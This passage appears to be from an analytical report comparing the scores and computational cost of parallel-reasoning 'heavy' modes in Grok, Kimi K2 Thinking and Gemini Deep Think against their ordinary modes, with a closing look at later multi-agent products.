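The Chinese company Moonshot AI was more specific about the heavy mode of its open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a mode that runs eight traces at the same time and then "reflectively aggregates all outputs" into a final result. The last step synthesizes an answer from these attempts, and nothing in the description suggests that the traces read one another while they run. Moonshot did not explain whether the last step uses the full traces or only their conclusions, or whether the company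 trained the model for that step.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model generates many ideas at once and can keep "revising or combining" them before it answers. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Jack Rae, a Google DeepMind researcher, describing parallel chains of thought "that can integrate with each other".

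These remarks suggest that Deep Think's traces influence one another before the final answer. They could exchange notes as they work, as in LeaP, or go through repeated rounds of synthesis, as in RSA. Google's announcement leaves out the number of traces and the timing and content of any exchange.

It is hard to infer the computation behind each answer from the prices of these products. Grok 4 Heavy came with a $300-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Google limited Deep Think to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, who got a fixed number of prompts a day. Only Moonshot disclosed enough for a rough estimate. Eight traces use about eight times as many tokens as one, and the aggregation step adds more.

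### Scores in the ordinary and the heavier mode

The most widely reported test for these modes is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* describes it as 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 disciplines. The table also includes the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in which contestants write proofs.

Grok 4's scores on the full HLE are from Scientific American. Gemini's are from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The rest are from a table that Moonshot compiled and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) reproduces. All scores are percentages.

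| Model and test | Ordinary mode | Heavier mode | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, HLE, all questions | 38.6 | 44.4 | Both modes |
| Grok 4, HLE, text only | 41.0 | 50.7 | Both modes |
| Grok 4, HMMT 2025 | 93.9 | 96.7 | Ordinary mode; heavier mode not stated |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, HLE, text only | 44.9 | 51.0 | Ordinary mode; heavier mode not stated |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, AIME 2025 | 99.1 | 100.0 | Ordinary mode; heavier mode not stated |
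| Kimi K2 Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 95.1 | 97.5 | Ordinary mode; heavier mode not stated |
| Gemini 2.5, HLE, all questions | 21.6 | 34.8 | Neither mode |
| Gemini 2.5, AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 99.2 | Neither mode |
| Gemini 2.5, IMO 2025 | 31.6 | 60.7 | Neither mode |

The heavier mode scored higher in every row, by 0.9 to 29.1 points. Tool use can easily distort such comparisons. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 23.9% on HLE without tools, 44.9% when it could search the web and run code, and 51.0% with both tools and heavy mode. Tools added 21 points and heavy mode added about six, so comparing 23.9% with 51.0% would overstate the effect of the extra traces.

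Small differences in test conditions can change a score as much as adding traces does. Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts models and test data, because answers to HLE may have leaked there. Without the block, a single trace scored 51.3%, slightly more than the 51.0% that the heavy mode scored with it.

Moonshot's table also makes a misleading comparison between OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which Moonshot treats as the heavy mode. The table shows a gain of only 0.3 points on HLE with tools, from 41.7% to 42.0%, but Moonshot measured the first score itself on the text-only questions, and the second is OpenAI's official score. OpenAI's official score for ordinary GPT-5 on the full set is 35.2%. If its GPT-5 Pro score is also for the full set, the gain is 6.8 points, close to those for Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

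### How much a vote could explain

The heavier mode makes several attempts, so part of its gain could come from having more answers to choose from. For Kimi K2 Thinking on AIME, a majority vote could explain the whole gain. Moonshot averaged the ordinary score over 16 runs of 30 problems, or 480 answers, so a score of 99.1% means about four were wrong. Even if all four were on the same problem, the other 12 answers to it were right, so a vote over those runs would also have scored 100%.

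The HMMT result is less conclusive. About 24 of the 480 answers were wrong. If a problem's 16 runs split between two answers, the wrong one needs at least nine runs to win a vote. Ignoring ties, a vote would therefore have missed at most two problems and scored between 93.3% and 100%. The heavy mode's 97.5% falls within that range.

The same calculation isn't possible for HLE, because its thousands of questions could each have a different mix of right and wrong answers. Voting may also add little on very hard questions if errors are correlated. The six-point gain on HLE could come from voting-like selection, new reasoning in the last step, or both.

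Google's IMO comparison comes closest to controlling for extra attempts. Google DeepMind scored Deep Think on single attempts but took the other models' results from MathArena, which reported the best of 32 attempts. Deep Think still scored almost twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.6%. Extra sampling alone is unlikely to explain that lead, unless MathArena's method of picking the best attempt worked badly.

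However, Deep Think also had training that the ordinary model lacked. Google DeepMind used new reinforcement learning techniques that draw on more data about multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and gave the model high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. Google also let it think for longer. Any of these changes could raise an IMO score without any exchange between reasoning traces. In the PaCoRe tests, training accounted for most of the apparent advantage of synthesis over voting on one olympiad benchmark.

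Outsiders had trouble testing Gemini 2.5 Deep Think independently. For *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI had to use the Gemini app because Google offered no API. There, the model could search the web and run code internally, which makes Google's scores without tools hard to reproduce. Epoch AI also tested a different version from the one that reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO. Google said the gold-medal version takes hours per problem, and described the public version as faster and at bronze level.

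### Deep Think and the model underneath it

Google followed with Gemini 3 Deep Think in December 2025. In a company announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) credited its results to "advanced parallel reasoning". Deep Think scored 41.0% on HLE without tools, 3.5 points above ordinary Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5%. That gain is about a quarter of the 13.2-point gap between the two modes of Gemini 2.5.

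An updated mode in February 2026 scored 48.4%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* compares that score with Gemini 3 Pro's, although the new mode runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model's scores are in a separate model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The next table shows the scores of all three in percent.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
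| HLE, no tools | 37.5 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| HLE, search and code | 45.8 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1 | 77.1 | 84.6 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.0 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| IMO 2025 | 14.3 | – | 81.5 |

Deep Think scores 10.9 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on HLE without tools and 53.5 points higher on ARC-AGI-2, but only 4.0 and 7.5 points higher than the model it runs on. Most of the advantage in Google's own comparison therefore came from a better underlying model. On HLE with search and code, the mode adds only two points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% on the same test in its ordinary mode.

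Even the smaller gains may not be exact. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it computed Deep Think's HLE scores itself but took the Gemini 3 Pro score from a leaderboard run by Scale AI. Differences in prompts or marking could account for part of a gap of a few points.

The IMO row has no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the mode's contribution there is unknown. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.3%, less than half of what the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on the same problems in the 2025 card. The older model is unlikely to be that much better at proofs. Its score came from the best of 32 attempts, which could explain much of the difference if Gemini 3 Pro had only one.

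New models in their ordinary mode have also quickly overtaken the previous model's heavier mode. On HLE without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% against 34.8% for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 44.4% against 41.0% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Running parallel traces gave roughly the same gain on this test as waiting a few months for the next model.

### A comparison that allows for cost

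Google DeepMind published one finding that accounts for the cost of inference. Its safety assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with and without Deep Think. After adjusting for inference cost, the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think. Even with a lot of inference, the results did not suggest that Deep Think made the model more capable.

The card gives no figures for this comparison, and the result may not carry over to mathematics. In an attack, the model usually has to act on a computer and read the response many times, so many short attempts may work better than a few that each use more compute. Still, the finding shows that a mode can raise scores on hard exam questions and be an inefficient use of compute on other work.

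This test compares the complete Deep Think mode with the ordinary one, so it does not isolate the effect of exchange either. To do that, a developer would have to compare the mode with a vote over traces from the same trained model, using equal compute. None of the comparisons above does this.

Outside researchers could run such a test on Kimi K2 Thinking because its weights are public. They could sample eight traces per question and compare the answer chosen by a vote with the answer the model gives after aggregating the same traces. They would have to write their own aggregation prompt because Moonshot's announcement does not include one. Grok 4 Heavy and Deep Think are closed, so only their developers can switch off whatever exchange takes place inside them.

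### Successors in late 2026

Newer models have replaced most of those in the tables. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) ranked that Google model first on the firm's index and also gave results for Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The documentation for the latest multi-agent products gives more detail about how they are organized but is less useful for judging accuracy.

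xAI, now called SpaceXAI, offers developers a successor to Grok 4 Heavy. SpaceXAI's *Multi Agent*, a guide last updated in November 2026, offers a choice of four or 16 agents, which "discuss and collaborate" on a request. A leader agent then combines the discussion into the final answer. Unlike the 2025 announcement, the guide therefore gives the number of agents and makes clear that they communicate before the answer. It leaves out how many rounds they take, who reads whom and how the leader handles disagreement.

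The agents in this product also do different jobs, such as searching the web, analysing data and combining findings, so they can give one another new evidence, unlike copies with the same prompt.

SpaceXAI charges for every agent's tokens, including reasoning tokens, so customers can measure the cost of an answer. But it hides the other agents' reasoning and outputs, returning them only in encrypted form if a customer asks, so customers cannot count harmful and beneficial revisions the way researchers can in open debates. Customers can compare four agents with 16, but that changes both the number of agents and the amount of computation.

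The guide includes no benchmark scores and lists only one model, a version of Grok 4.20 optimized for coordinating agents. SpaceXAI has since released newer models, including Grok 4.6 (*Introducing Grok 4.6*, 2026).

OpenAI has a similar feature in beta for GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models. A root agent creates subagents, gives each a task and writes the final answer. The agents can send messages, wait for updates and interrupt one another, much like the threads that Liu, Arora and colleagues used to solve Sudoku. Up to three subagents run at once by default, but developers can raise that limit.

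OpenAI recommends the feature mainly for work that splits into independent parts, such as searching a large codebase or researching several sources. It warns that extra agents can use more tokens and may help less on tasks that depend on "a single ordered chain of reasoning". Many mathematical derivations depend on such a chain. But OpenAI also suggests using agents to explore separate approaches to one problem, which is closer to the synthesis schemes that did well on competition mathematics.
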